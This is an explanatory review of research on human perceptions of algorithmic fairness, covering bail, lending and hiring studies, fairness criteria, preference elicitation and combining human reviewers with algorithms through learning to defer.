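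Even with this audience, Tong and colleagues avoided showing base rates because they feared confusing people. If 1% of a group has cancer, a model that always predicts "no cancer" is right 99% of the time, and participants would have needed to realise this to interpret the figures. The choice is understandable given how badly people handle base rates, but it means the experiment measured reactions to unequal accuracy, not to the unequal base rates that make the criteria conflict. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed cancers from false alarms. Still, if people accept a gap when it has one cause and reject the same gap when it has another, no criterion that ignores causes can match their judgements.

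### Which facts the decision uses

The group criteria also ignore which facts a decision is based on. In a series of surveys for *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people whether it was fair to decide on bail using ten kinds of facts about a defendant from the questionnaire behind COMPAS. The majority considered half of them unfair.

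To explain these judgements, the researchers proposed eight considerations, drawn from law, philosophy and social science.

| Consideration | Example from the COMPAS questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Can a court assess the fact reliably? | Whether the defendant thinks a hungry person has a right to steal |
| Is it relevant to the decision? | Grades in high school |
| Is it private? | Drug use as a juvenile |
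| Did the defendant choose it? | Whether a parent was ever arrested |
| Does it make crime more or less likely? | The current charge |
| Does using it create a vicious circle? | How many friends have been arrested |
| Does using it lead to unequal outcomes between groups? | Crime in the neighbourhood |
| Does membership of a group cause it? | How many friends have been arrested |

The vicious circle arises when courts jail people for longer because their friends have criminal records, which leaves more people with such friends.

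When participants in a pilot survey chose reasons for their ratings from this list, they picked relevance in 74% of their answers, and reliability and the effect on crime in more than 40% each. Fewer than 3% gave a reason outside the list. A simple statistical model could predict with over 85% accuracy whether a person would call a fact fair to use, based on that person's assessments of the eight properties. The two properties about groups, which are closest to what group criteria measure, did not contribute significantly to the prediction.

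Participants often disagreed about whether a fact was fair to use. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that these disagreements were mostly about the fact's properties, particularly what causes what, and much less about how to weigh those properties. They hope data can settle the factual disputes, after which people might agree on what is fair.

That may be too optimistic, because some of the properties are only partly factual. Someone who says school grades are irrelevant to bail may mean that grades don't predict crime, or that courts shouldn't count them even if they do. People may also call a fact irrelevant because they have already decided that using it is unfair. The experiment by Nyarko and colleagues is better evidence that factual beliefs matter. Reading a short passage about police practice made people much less opposed to a tool that takes race into account.

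A later survey gives some reason to think that people of different politics share an order of priorities. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans how fair it would be for a bail algorithm to use each of eight facts. Conservatives rated most of them as fairer to use than liberals did, by about one point out of seven between the political extremes. But all political groups ranked the facts in almost the same order, with the current charge and adult criminal record at the top, followed by juvenile offences, and then age, gender and race.

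The 15% of respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records at least 0.7 points lower than the others did. Attending a hearing may change people's minds, but people who attend one may also differ in other ways, such as having a relative who was arrested young.

### Whom people think society has wronged

People can see a decision that favours one group as a remedy or as discrimination, depending on what they believe about that group's past. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, 1,193 Americans read about an algorithm that recommends people for job interviews or for release on bail. Some read that it prioritised groups that had historically faced discrimination when candidates or defendants were otherwise similar. Others read that it prioritised historically favoured groups or that it treated everyone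 equally, and the rest read nothing about groups.

The descriptions never named the groups, so participants had to supply their own. When asked which groups in their country were marginalised, 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. Two participants who read the same description could therefore have pictured the algorithm helping different people.

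In the hiring experiment, liberals were more likely than conservatives to name each of these four groups. They also trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm more, although their ratings of its fairness were not reliably higher. In the bail experiment, participants' race made more difference than their politics. White participants rated the affirmative algorithm as less fair than other participants did, and they were also less likely to name racial minorities as marginalised.

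The evidence that these beliefs cause the disagreement is indirect. The two sets of answers vary with politics and race in similar ways, but this doesn't show that people who changed their minds about who is marginalised would also change their ratings.

A third of the participants first read two paragraphs about how employers or courts had long favoured some groups over others, but they rated the algorithms no differently from the other participants. The passage about policing in the experiment by Nyarko and colleagues may have worked better because it went beyond a general statement about injustice and explained how unequal treatment had distorted the arrest records the tool used to make its predictions.

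### Who decides

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, kept the predictions identical and changed only who had supposedly made them. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, one at a time, with a prediction of how likely each was to repay. Five applicants were men and five were women, and four of each repaid. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others read that a statistical model had. After each case, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid and rated the prediction.

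In every version, the assessor wrongly expected four of the eight repayers to default. In the unbiased version these were two men and two women, so the predictions met equal opportunity exactly. In the biased version they were all four of the women who repaid, which is the largest possible violation.

At the end, participants rated the model about a third of a standard deviation less fair than the analyst. They also rated it less accurate and harder to understand, although its accuracy was identical and they had the same information about each applicant. Ratings did not differ significantly before the first mistake. The gap appeared afterwards, and it widened significantly only if the assessor was biased. The biased analyst's final ratings were about the same as the unbiased model's, although the two differ sharply on equal opportunity. Each version had only about 45 participants, so the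 study could have missed a modest difference between them.

Participants may have held the model to a higher standard, and they may also have expected it to behave differently in future. An analyst who misjudges four women might have had a bad day, while a model with the same record will probably repeat the pattern for every woman who applies. Mok and colleagues kept the ten cases identical, but could not control what participants assumed about later decisions. Some objections had little to do with fairness in lending. One participant who saw the unbiased model wrote, "This is why humans are better. Why let models take our jobs?"

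Other findings are mixed. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) cites a review that found no clear pattern in whether people think humans or algorithms decide more fairly, and a survey of 958 Dutch adults who, on the whole, expected artificial intelligence to be fairer. People who answer a general question may imagine an algorithm that works well, whereas Mok and colleagues' participants watched one fail. That would fit the finding that the gap appeared only after a mistake.

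Szafran and Bach analysed reasons people gave in their own words. In 2021, members of a representative German online panel read about computer programs used in banking, criminal justice, hiring and services for the unemployed. Depending on the version, the program made the decision, recommended one or only processed the data. Respondents rated how fair the process was and explained their rating for the first scenario they saw.

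In 745 of the 3,404 answers that the researchers could classify, respondents said that every person is unique, so one can't predict someone's behaviour from that of others. In another 600, they said that data can't capture a whole life, and in 513 that only a human should decide about a human. Just 11 answers mentioned that an algorithm might perpetuate historical discrimination. The scenarios included no information about groups or error rates, so this low count doesn't show that Germans are indifferent to discrimination. But the most common objection, that every person is unique, applies to any statistical prediction, so a lender can't answer it by equalising error rates.

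### Explanations and appeals

Lindermayr and colleagues argue that formal metrics are especially likely to miss whether people receive respectful treatment, an adequate explanation and a chance to contest the decision. They present no data of their own, but an earlier experiment by a team mostly at Delft University of Technology tested two of these, along with human oversight.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people read about a bank's algorithm that rejected Kim's loan application. The rejection was the same for everyone, but the procedure varied in three ways.

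- **Explanation:** Some participants saw how much each fact had counted and what would have led to approval, while others saw only which facts the bank had asked for.
- **Oversight:** Either the process was fully automated, or a bank employee checked cases where the algorithm was unsure.
- **Appeal:** Kim could do nothing, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a new human reviewer for a fresh decision.

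Explanations greatly improved ratings of the information Kim received, and either form of appeal improved ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that it had none. Yet in written comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read that an employee would check uncertain cases. They may have wanted Kim to be able to talk to somebody, which an internal check doesn't allow. Some wanted a human to make every final decision.

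Appeals improved ratings of the procedure partly because one of the seven questions was about whether decisions could be corrected. This question showed by far the largest improvement. Participants also thought that appeals gave Kim more of a voice, but the average rating only rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the type of appeal, on a scale from −3 to 3. In earlier work that Yurrita and colleagues cite, Vaccaro and colleagues tested several designs for appeals and found that none made people see the decision as fairer.

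People who rated the procedure more highly also rated the decision process as fairer overall. Each additional point for the procedure went with roughly 0.9 more points for overall fairness, compared with about 0.3 for each additional point for information. These are correlations between answers in the same questionnaire, so a person's general impression of the bank may have influenced all the answers.

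Half of the participants read that Kim wanted a loan to buy a house, and half that Kim wanted one to go on holiday. The holiday group thought that facts such as income and credit score were a less adequate basis for the decision, although the two groups' ratings of the procedure as a whole did not differ clearly. People's views on which facts a lender may use therefore can't simply be carried over from one kind of loan to another.

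### Letting people design the test

Most of these experiments asked people to rate something researchers had designed. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) instead asked people without training in artificial intelligence to act as fairness auditors. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants examined an algorithm that rates applicants as good or bad credit risks, using a German dataset with 20 facts about each person. They chose the facts on which the algorithm should not discriminate, picked a fairness criterion for each, and said how large a violation they would tolerate.

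According to Luo and colleagues, experts who work with this dataset often check only age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The 26 participants whose answers the researchers analysed wanted to protect applicants on the basis of about six facts each, and every fact except the loan amount was chosen by at least one person. Gender, foreign worker status and age were the most popular, but 15 people chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, and 12 chose the number of dependants. Participants often gave the reason that a fact had nothing to do with repaying a loan. Some also thought that a lender shouldn't judge people's choices, such as what they wanted to spend the money on.

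Nobody chose demographic parity, although the software offered and explained it. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular criterion, with 31 of the 128 choices. The software defined it as giving a person the same result if one fact about them changes and everything else stays the same. An algorithm that never receives an applicant's gender automatically meets this requirement for gender, even if it relies on facts closely linked to gender. Participants who chose this criterion were therefore asking for something close to leaving the fact out, much like people who object to the use of certain facts in bail decisions.

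The study probably understates how common this view is, because it excluded answers from people who cared most directly about the procedure. Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but set aside four who judged fairness by whether the algorithm used the right facts to assess what an applicant could afford. They also left out some answers from three others who wanted certain facts removed from the algorithm. These exclusions made sense for a study of outcomes.

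Twenty of the 26 participants used different criteria for different facts. In 28 of the 128 cases they devised their own, usually by combining existing ones. For example, some wanted both equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness, so that creditworthy people in each group would have the same chance of a good rating and no individual's rating would depend on an irrelevant fact. Nine participants said that understanding the criteria took considerable time and effort. The participants were mostly young and nearly all had a degree, so their choices are weak evidence of how often the wider public would want such combinations.

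Participants tolerated little unfairness. Their average limit was 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalised odds by foreign worker status, whereas experts often allow a difference of 10% or, following the American four-fifths rule, 20%. These percentages don't all measure the same thing, and participants didn't have to give up any accuracy or loans to get a stricter limit. Such limits may also be hard to check. If creditworthy applicants in two groups each have an 80% chance of approval, and an auditor looks at 50 of them from each group, the approval rates will differ by more than 3.2 percentage points about 70% of the time by chance.

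## Can fairness judgements be written as a formula?

No criterion has matched people's judgements in every study. Researchers may not have found the right one yet, they may be looking for it in data that cannot contain it, or it may not exist. Each possibility corresponds to a claim about people's judgements, and the claims get stronger from top to bottom:

- No existing criterion fits them.
- No criterion fits them if it uses only people's groups, recorded features and outcomes, and the decisions about them.
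- No stable formula of any kind fits them.

There is good evidence for the weakest claim. Demographic parity matched most people's choices in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, but none of the auditors in Luo and colleagues' study picked it. However, some of those auditors combined existing criteria into new ones, so part of the problem may be that the standard list of criteria is too short. The two stronger claims need separate arguments.

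### Two lenders with the same data

Hardt and colleagues constructed an argument against every purely statistical criterion, including their own equal opportunity. It can be told with two lenders, each of which has equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. At both lenders, 88% of group A would repay and 12% of group B would. (The gap is this large only because it keeps the formulas simple.)

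The first lender has a number for each applicant's payment record. In both groups, the record averages 1 among people who would repay and −1 among people who would not, with a bell-shaped scatter around each average. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds that an applicant repays is

2 × record + 2 in group A, and 2 × record − 2 in group B.

The first term comes from the record and the second from the group's base rate. The most accurate score is therefore the record plus 1 for group A and the record minus 1 for group B. With a record of 0, an applicant from group A has an 88% chance of repaying and an applicant from group B has a 12% chance, so the lender scores them 1 and -1.

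The second lender knows each applicant's income. Group membership affects income, but people with the same income are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. On a suitable scale, the logarithm of the odds of repayment is 2 × income, so the most accurate score is income.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of incomes in each group to match that of the first lender's scores exactly, so every combination of group, score and outcome is equally common at both lenders.

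| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | Record, plus 1 for group A or minus 1 for group B | Income |
| Best score that meets equalised odds | Record | Income, minus 1 for group A or plus 1 for group B |

Any criterion that uses only group, score and outcome must give both lenders the same result. At both, the most accurate score violates equalised odds but satisfies calibration within groups. Yet many people would say that the first lender marks applicants down for their group, while the second considers only what they earn. To meet equalised odds, the first lender would have to stop using group in its score, while the second would have to start using it.

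An auditor cannot solve this problem by collecting more data. Suppose the auditor has a file with every applicant's group, payment record and income, and income always equals the record plus or minus 1. Hardt and colleagues show that both causal stories fit such a file. The auditor can choose between them only by knowing what the columns mean or by assuming what causes what.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that people judge the two lenders differently, and Hardt and colleagues relied on intuition for this assumption. The experiment by Nyarko and colleagues supports it, since reading a passage about why arrest records differ changed people's views of using race. The argument also shows only that a statistical criterion must fail in at least one case. The criterion could still agree with people's judgements in most of the cases a lender handles.

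### Adding causes to the formula

An obvious reply is to add the missing information to the formula. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a causal criterion, the absence of "unresolved discrimination", that distinguishes the two situations. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A score is discriminatory if the arrows lead from group membership to the score without passing through a factor that counts as a legitimate reason for the difference. The most accurate score fails at the first lender because group membership affects it directly. At the second lender, group membership affects the score only through income, so the score passes if income counts as a legitimate reason.

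Applying the criterion requires the diagram and a moral decision about which factors are legitimate, and a table of past loans provides neither. The diagram has to come from experiments, outside knowledge or assumption. Someone who thinks group B earns less because of past discrimination may reject income as a legitimate factor, and then both lenders fail. The formula makes it easier to see where people disagree, but they still have to settle the disagreement themselves.

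Not every causal criterion distinguishes between the lenders either. The full form of counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have received the same score if she had belonged to the other group. At the second lender, her income, and therefore her score, would probably have been different, so both lenders fail. The second lender passes the simpler version in Luo and colleagues' software, which changes only the applicant's group and holds everything else fixed. The first lender fails this version if it uses the group label, but passes if it uses a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home.

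A formula based on causal criteria can therefore match people's reactions to these two lenders, but it needs inputs that lenders seldom have and that critics can dispute.

### The case against any formula

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) makes a broader objection. It describes a "formalism trap", the mistake of thinking that a mathematical definition can capture a concept like fairness, when fairness also depends on procedure and context and remains open to challenge. *Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) reports a similar view among sociologists and treats fairness as something people negotiate. For example, a bank may want its system to be impartial, while its customers want it to consider their personal circumstances. The paper also cites a study of an algorithm for distributing donated food, in which the people involved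 disagreed about whether to aim for efficiency, equality or equity, and about how to assess need.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity is too large and what can justify it. They still recommend a standard statistic as a starting point for judges, so they object only to letting a formula decide the outcome.

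These critics combine several objections, and some are easier to answer than others. Fairness judgements depend on context, but a formula can in principle take the context as an input. For example, if people accept a fact as grounds for refusing a mortgage but not a holiday loan, the formula can include the purpose of the loan.

Framing effects are a more serious problem for a formula. When van Berkel and colleagues showed people similar data as text or as a scatterplot, the format changed which facts participants thought an algorithm should use. A formula could include the format as an input, but it would then be useless as a standard, because a lender could make a policy count as fairer just by changing how the data was presented. Lindermayr and colleagues suggest that judgements may also change with use. They expect people to judge a system against their own, possibly mistaken, idea of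 how it works, and they think that accepting a system may in turn change how fair it seems. If so, a formula fitted before a system's launch could be out of date once people have used the system.

Disagreement about values is a separate problem. If a bank and its customers each judge consistently, each side could have its own formula, but no single formula would fit both sides' judgements.

*Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) makes a mathematical argument, which differs from the critique above despite the similar claim in its subtitle that fairness is "NOT an optimization problem". It shows that the best way to satisfy a group criterion is sometimes to deliberately choose a worse candidate over a better one from the same group, which Favier and Calders call cherry-picking.

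Suppose, for example, that the bank from the first section must achieve predictive parity by lowering the repayment rate among approved applicants in group A from 86% to group B's 63%. If it relaxes its standards until it has approved the 12 remaining repayers, it has to make 39 extra loans. If it lends only to people who are certain to default, it needs only 20, so a bank that wants to make as few extra loans as possible will choose the defaulters.

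Not every criterion has this effect. Favier and Calders cite earlier proofs that, for a common measure of a decision's value, a lender can best meet demographic parity or equal opportunity by using a separate cut-off for each group, without cherry-picking. They also define cherry-picking with their own formula, so a designer could add a ban on it as a further constraint. They prove that this constraint can conflict with the best solution under a group criterion. This result is a reason to distrust particular formulas, but it doesn't show whether people's fairness judgements can be written as a formula.

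### What consistent judgements guarantee

In one sense, a formula nearly always exists. Suppose a person can compare any two options in a finite set and say which is fairer or that they are equally fair. Suppose also that her judgements are transitive, so that if she finds x at least as fair as y, and y at least as fair as z, she finds x at least as fair as z. Now give each option a score:

score(x) = the number of options that x is at least as fair as, counting x itself.

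These scores reproduce all her judgements. If x is at least as fair as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as fair as every option counted in y's score, so its score is at least as high. If x is strictly fairer than y, its score is higher, because x is counted in its own score but not in y's. If there are infinitely many options, scores may fail to reproduce her judgements, for example if she always prefers the smaller gap between groups and considers accuracy only to break ties. Real lenders have finitely many applicants, so this matters little in practice.

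Anyone who claims that no formula fits a person's judgements must therefore show that the judgements are incomplete or inconsistent. The framing effects are evidence of inconsistency. So is the treasure experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, in which people seemed to switch criteria when the question changed, although their answers may not have been fairness judgements. Sasaki and colleagues found that people choose different criteria for hiring and for school prizes, but that is compatible with consistent judgements.

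But a formula that is guaranteed to exist may be no more than a long list. Twenty yes-or-no facts can distinguish over a million kinds of applicant, and nobody can compare them all. A designer needs a short formula that she can learn from a few dozen of a person's answers and use to predict the rest. Whether one exists is an empirical question. Researchers have tried to answer it through fairness elicitation, which means asking people to judge particular cases and working out a criterion from their judgements.

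### Learning a criterion from pairs of people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, start from the idea that people often can't define fairness but can recognise unfairness when they see it. Their method presents pairs of people and asks whether the two should be treated alike, whether one should be treated at least as well as the other, or whether neither is necessary. Each answer becomes a constraint on the algorithm. If a judge thinks that person j should be treated at least as well as person i, the algorithm has to satisfy

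P(favourable prediction for i) − P(favourable prediction for j) ≤ γ + α.

Here γ is a tolerance for every pair, and α is the extra violation allowed for this pair. "Treat these two alike" produces two such constraints, one in each direction. Suppose i gets a favourable prediction 80% of the time and j 50% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.1, the extra violation is 0.2. The method multiplies this by the share of judges who asked for the constraint, and the average of these products over all the pairs must stay below a second limit, η. The designer sets γ and η, and the algorithm finds the most accurate predictions within those limits. It works in rounds, raising the penalty on the pairs with the worst violations and then retraining.

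Jung and colleagues tested the method by showing 43 undergraduates 50 pairs of defendants each from the COMPAS data and asking whether the two in each pair should get the same prediction. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether they had reoffended. Without constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of the time. The algorithm could largely satisfy some students' judgements with almost no loss of accuracy. For others, it could do no better than mix its best predictions with random ones, and satisfying their judgements fully raised the error rate to 50%.

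The number of pairs that a student marked explained only part of this difference. Which pairs they chose also mattered: at a tolerance of 0.3, error rates differed by up to 8 percentage points among students who had each marked about 16 pairs. Enforcing the judgements more strictly tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, but did much less for the gaps between other racial groups. The students' judgements therefore only partly matched the formal criterion of equal false positive rates.

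The students were not defendants, and the error rates were measured on the same cases the algorithm was trained on. The students also could not ask for one person to be treated better, so an algorithm could satisfy every request to treat two people alike by treating everybody equally badly. Jung and colleagues accept this because they want to capture fairness, not justice. They recall that the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly said the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit him without provocation but did the same to everyone else.

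A newer study, *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), uses people's judgements to set how far apart two scores may be. Ten annotators first judged whether pairs of COMPAS defendants were similar, with race hidden. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.55 for 500 pairs of Black defendants and 0.51 for 500 pairs of white defendants. Next, 30 Black and 30 white respondents judged whether gaps between the risk scores of similar defendants were acceptable. Agreement within each panel was only about 0.4. The typical limit was about 4 percentage points for Black respondents and about 6 for white respondents, but the evidence for a real difference between the panels was weak.

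Shah then trained models to respect these limits. Compared with a uniform limit of 10 points, one training method reduced violations from 22% to 3% and lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. Shah also took the model trained with the 10-point limit and moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 50%, so that 70% became 52% and 30% became 48%. This removed all violations, and accuracy stayed at 68.1% because every defendant was still on the same side of 50%. A court that uses 50% as its cut-off would make the same decisions as before, so it could still treat two defendants differently when people consider them alike. The formula reflects what respondents said about scores, but it doesn't prevent this difference in treatment, which is probably what mattered to them.

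### Learning how much each fact counts

Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, chose a general form of criterion in advance and used people's answers to fill it in. The form comes from economic theories of equal opportunity and has three ingredients. A person's desert is whatever can justify a better or worse result, circumstance is whatever should make no difference, and utility is how much the decision benefits or harms the person. The criterion is

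P(utility ≤ u | desert d, circumstance c) is the same for every c.

The framework requires that equally deserving people have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. This requirement becomes equalised odds if desert is the true outcome, circumstance is group membership and utility is the prediction. The framework therefore turns the choice of criterion into questions that non-experts can answer.

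Ninety people recruited online each answered 55 questions about hypothetical defendants from the COMPAS data. Five questions were about whether a fact such as age may affect a decision. In another 25, they chose which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and in the remaining 25, which one benefited more from the algorithm's prediction. Yaghini and colleagues assumed that people add up weighted facts about each defendant and usually pick the one with the higher total. They estimated the weights from each person's choices. The average weights for deserving leniency were as follows.

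| Fact about the defendant | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Faces a felony charge | −0.46 |
| Will reoffend | −0.41 |
| Number of earlier convictions | −0.25 |
| Is male | −0.19 |
| Is under 25 | +0.13 |
| Is not white | +0.11 |

(The weight for earlier convictions isn't directly comparable with the others, because it applies to a count instead of a yes-or-no fact.)

Equalised odds would give weight only to whether a defendant will reoffend, but these participants gave about as much weight to the charge as to reoffending. They also seemed to contradict themselves. Most said that race should not affect the decision, and on balance they said the same of gender, but both affected whom they considered deserving. The fitted criterion therefore requires equal prospects for equally deserving people of every race, but its measure of who is equally deserving depends partly on race.

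The apparent inconsistency in people's judgements may come from the simple form of the formula. Some participants remarked that biased courts give certain races longer criminal records, so they may have used race to correct the record for that bias. This would be consistent, but a sum of weights can't express it. The sum can add the same bonus for every defendant who is not white, but it can't make an earlier conviction count for less in that defendant's case. A single figure for the bonus also obscures a disagreement, since the bonus averaged 0.16 among liberals and 0.01 among conservatives.

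Fitting weights to a person's answers doesn't test whether the formula has the right form, because the procedure returns weights even for someone who answers at random. Yaghini and colleagues decided on 25 questions by simulating participants who followed their model, and they assumed that the family of criteria fits. Testing the form requires using the fitted weights to predict answers that were not used to fit them.

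Metric elicitation offers such a test. In this approach, people compare whole algorithms instead of individuals. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that a judge has a hidden cost in mind and always prefers the algorithm with the lower cost. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, the cost is

One way to write a fairness judgement as a formula is as a weighted sum of error rates and the gaps in those rates between groups:

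(1 − λ) × (a₁ × FNR + a₂ × FPR) + λ × (b₁ × gap in FNR + b₂ × gap in FPR)

Here FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. λ sets the weight on the gaps relative to the error rates themselves, and the a and b terms weight the two types of error within each part.

FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, and each gap is the absolute difference between the groups' rates. The a's measure how bad each kind of mistake is, the b's measure how bad each gap is, and λ measures how much equality matters compared with accuracy.

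The procedure finds these numbers in stages. It first presents algorithms that treat both groups identically, so the gaps are zero and the answers reveal only the a's. It then presents algorithms that make the same decision about everybody in one group, which fixes the direction of each gap so the procedure can work out the b's. A final series finds λ. In each series, every few answers halve the range of possible values.

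Hiranandani and colleagues recovered the hidden costs of simulated judges almost perfectly, but those judges' costs had exactly this form. At the precision used in the study, the procedure needs several hundred comparisons even for two groups, and many of these comparisons are between algorithms that no lender would consider. The form can't represent predictive parity, or demographic parity when base rates differ. It also doesn't account for the direction of a gap, and neither do the standard group criteria, so it can't represent the view of Tetlock's liberals.

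Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried a simpler version on real people. Ten graduates in their twenties compared algorithms for diagnosing breast cancer, shown as flow charts and bar charts of the results for 100 patients. After about 20 comparisons, the researchers estimated a single number for each person, how much worse they considered a missed cancer than a false alarm, and used it to predict 15 further choices. The predictions were right 91% of the time on average, and at least 73% of the time for every participant.

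The study by Ali and colleagues is the best evidence here that a short formula can capture a person's judgements about an algorithm's mistakes. The participants could not confidently put a number on the trade-off when asked directly, but their choices implied one. These numbers ranged from a missed cancer being about twice as bad as a false alarm to about 30 times as bad. The study did not compare the formula with a simpler rule. Every participant considered missed cancers worse, so always picking the algorithm that misses fewer might have predicted the choices nearly as well. The task also left out patients' groups, so the result concerns how bad people consider each mistake, not fairness between groups.

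### Combining people who disagree

Even if every person had a reliable formula, a lender would still need one policy for everybody. Jung and colleagues tried combining people's judgements by enforcing all 1,432 constraints from their 43 students, but the algorithm again had to mix in random guesses. When they let it break the most troublesome constraints, it could match the accuracy of the unconstrained model while breaking about a quarter of the total, so most of the judgements were compatible with accurate prediction.

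Pooling forces such large changes to scores because constraints form chains. In an example from Shah, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One community wants the first and second person's scores to be within 0.05 of each other, and likewise the third and fourth person's. Another wants the same for the second and third, and for the fourth and fifth. Either community's constraints can be met without moving any score by more than 0.1. Meeting both sets links all five people, so the first and last scores, which started 1 apart, can differ by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, and at least one score has to move by 0.4 or more.

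Voting avoids this but can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose three people rank three criteria from best to worst.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
| Eli | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| Farah | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |

Dana and Farah prefer demographic parity to equal opportunity. Dana and Eli prefer equal opportunity to predictive parity. Eli and Farah prefer predictive parity to demographic parity. Each criterion loses to another by two votes to one. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no scoring of the criteria can reproduce them. If the group votes on two criteria first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes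 decides the result.

If three people ranked three criteria at random, a cycle like this would appear about 6% of the time. It can't appear if the options lie on a single scale, say from most accurate to most equal, and each person likes options less the further they are from his or her ideal point in either direction. This might be true of algorithms that differ only in how much accuracy they give up for equality, but probably not of criteria that equalise different things.

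Averaging people's weights, as Yaghini and colleagues did, always gives a consistent result. But it assumes that a weight of 0.2 means the same for everyone, and it can produce a compromise that nobody holds. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Yaghini and colleagues also tried a statistical model that keeps each person's weights close to a shared set, which gave earlier convictions a much larger weight because most participants agreed about them.

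Anyone using these methods must also decide whose judgements to include. The participants in Yaghini and colleagues' study were 73% white and 65% liberal, and the researchers warn against letting a simple majority decide the rights of a minority. They suggest involving defendants, communities and experts, perhaps giving more weight to people with more at stake, and overruling opinions that violate basic rights. Gibin and colleagues doubt that such consultation can work while developers control who takes part and what participants may change.

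## How a human and an algorithm are optimised together

A lender that has settled on a fairness criterion despite these disagreements still has to decide whose decisions the criterion covers, because banks, courts and hospitals often let an algorithm handle some cases and leave the rest to a human reviewer. Applicants experience only the combined result, so the criterion has to hold for the algorithm and the reviewer together. Learning to defer is a way of training an algorithm both to decide cases and to choose which ones to pass to the reviewer.

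### The combined decision

For each applicant, let h be the algorithm's decision and M the reviewer's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let r be 1 if the system passes the case to the reviewer and 0 if the algorithm decides. The system's decision is

D = r × M + (1 − r) × h.

The designer controls h and r, but not M. The usual aim is to make as few wrong decisions as possible. If Y is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for everyone else, this means minimising

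P(D ≠ Y) = P(r = 1 and M ≠ Y) + P(r = 0 and h ≠ Y).

The first term covers the reviewer's mistakes on the cases she receives, and the second covers the algorithm's mistakes on the cases it keeps. Neither term includes mistakes that the reviewer or the algorithm would have made on cases the other decides.

If accuracy is all that matters, the system should pass a case to the reviewer when she is at least as likely as the algorithm to get it right (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*). Suppose 70% of applicants with a certain record repay, and the algorithm approves them all, so it is right 70% of the time. If the reviewer judges 75% of these cases correctly, perhaps because she can ask about a missed payment, she should get them. If she judges only 65% correctly, the algorithm should keep them, even though it gets 30% wrong.

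A fairness constraint applies to D, the combined decision. For equal opportunity it is

|P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)| ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest gap the designer will tolerate. There is usually also a limit on the reviewer's time, P(r = 1) ≤ b. Joint optimisation means choosing h and r together so that the system makes as few mistakes as possible within these limits.

### Where the method came from

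An older approach, rejection learning, lets an algorithm decline cases for a fixed penalty. If the penalty for declining is 0.3 times the penalty for a mistake, the algorithm declines whenever its chance of being wrong is above 30%. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that somebody still has to decide the declined cases, and will be better at some than at others. They introduced learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty with the reviewer's own expected error on each case. The two methods are equivalent if that error is the same for every case, but can differ if it varies. For example, an algorithm may be bad at recognising melanoma without pigment, so rejection learning might decline those cases. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the algorithm should decide.

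Madras and colleagues included fairness in the method from the start by adding a penalty to the objective that grows as the system departs further from equalised odds. The penalty does not guarantee a particular limit on the gap in error rates between groups, so the designer has to increase its weight and retrain until the gap is small enough.

The researchers tested the method on the COMPAS data and on patient records, using simulated reviewers. On COMPAS, the simulated reviewer knew whether a defendant would later commit a violent crime. No judge could know this, but it stood in for information missing from the file. This reviewer was wrong in 24% of cases, compared with 29% for the algorithm. When the researchers gave the reviewer a strong racial bias, the system learned to offset it by sending the reviewer cases from the two groups at different rates.

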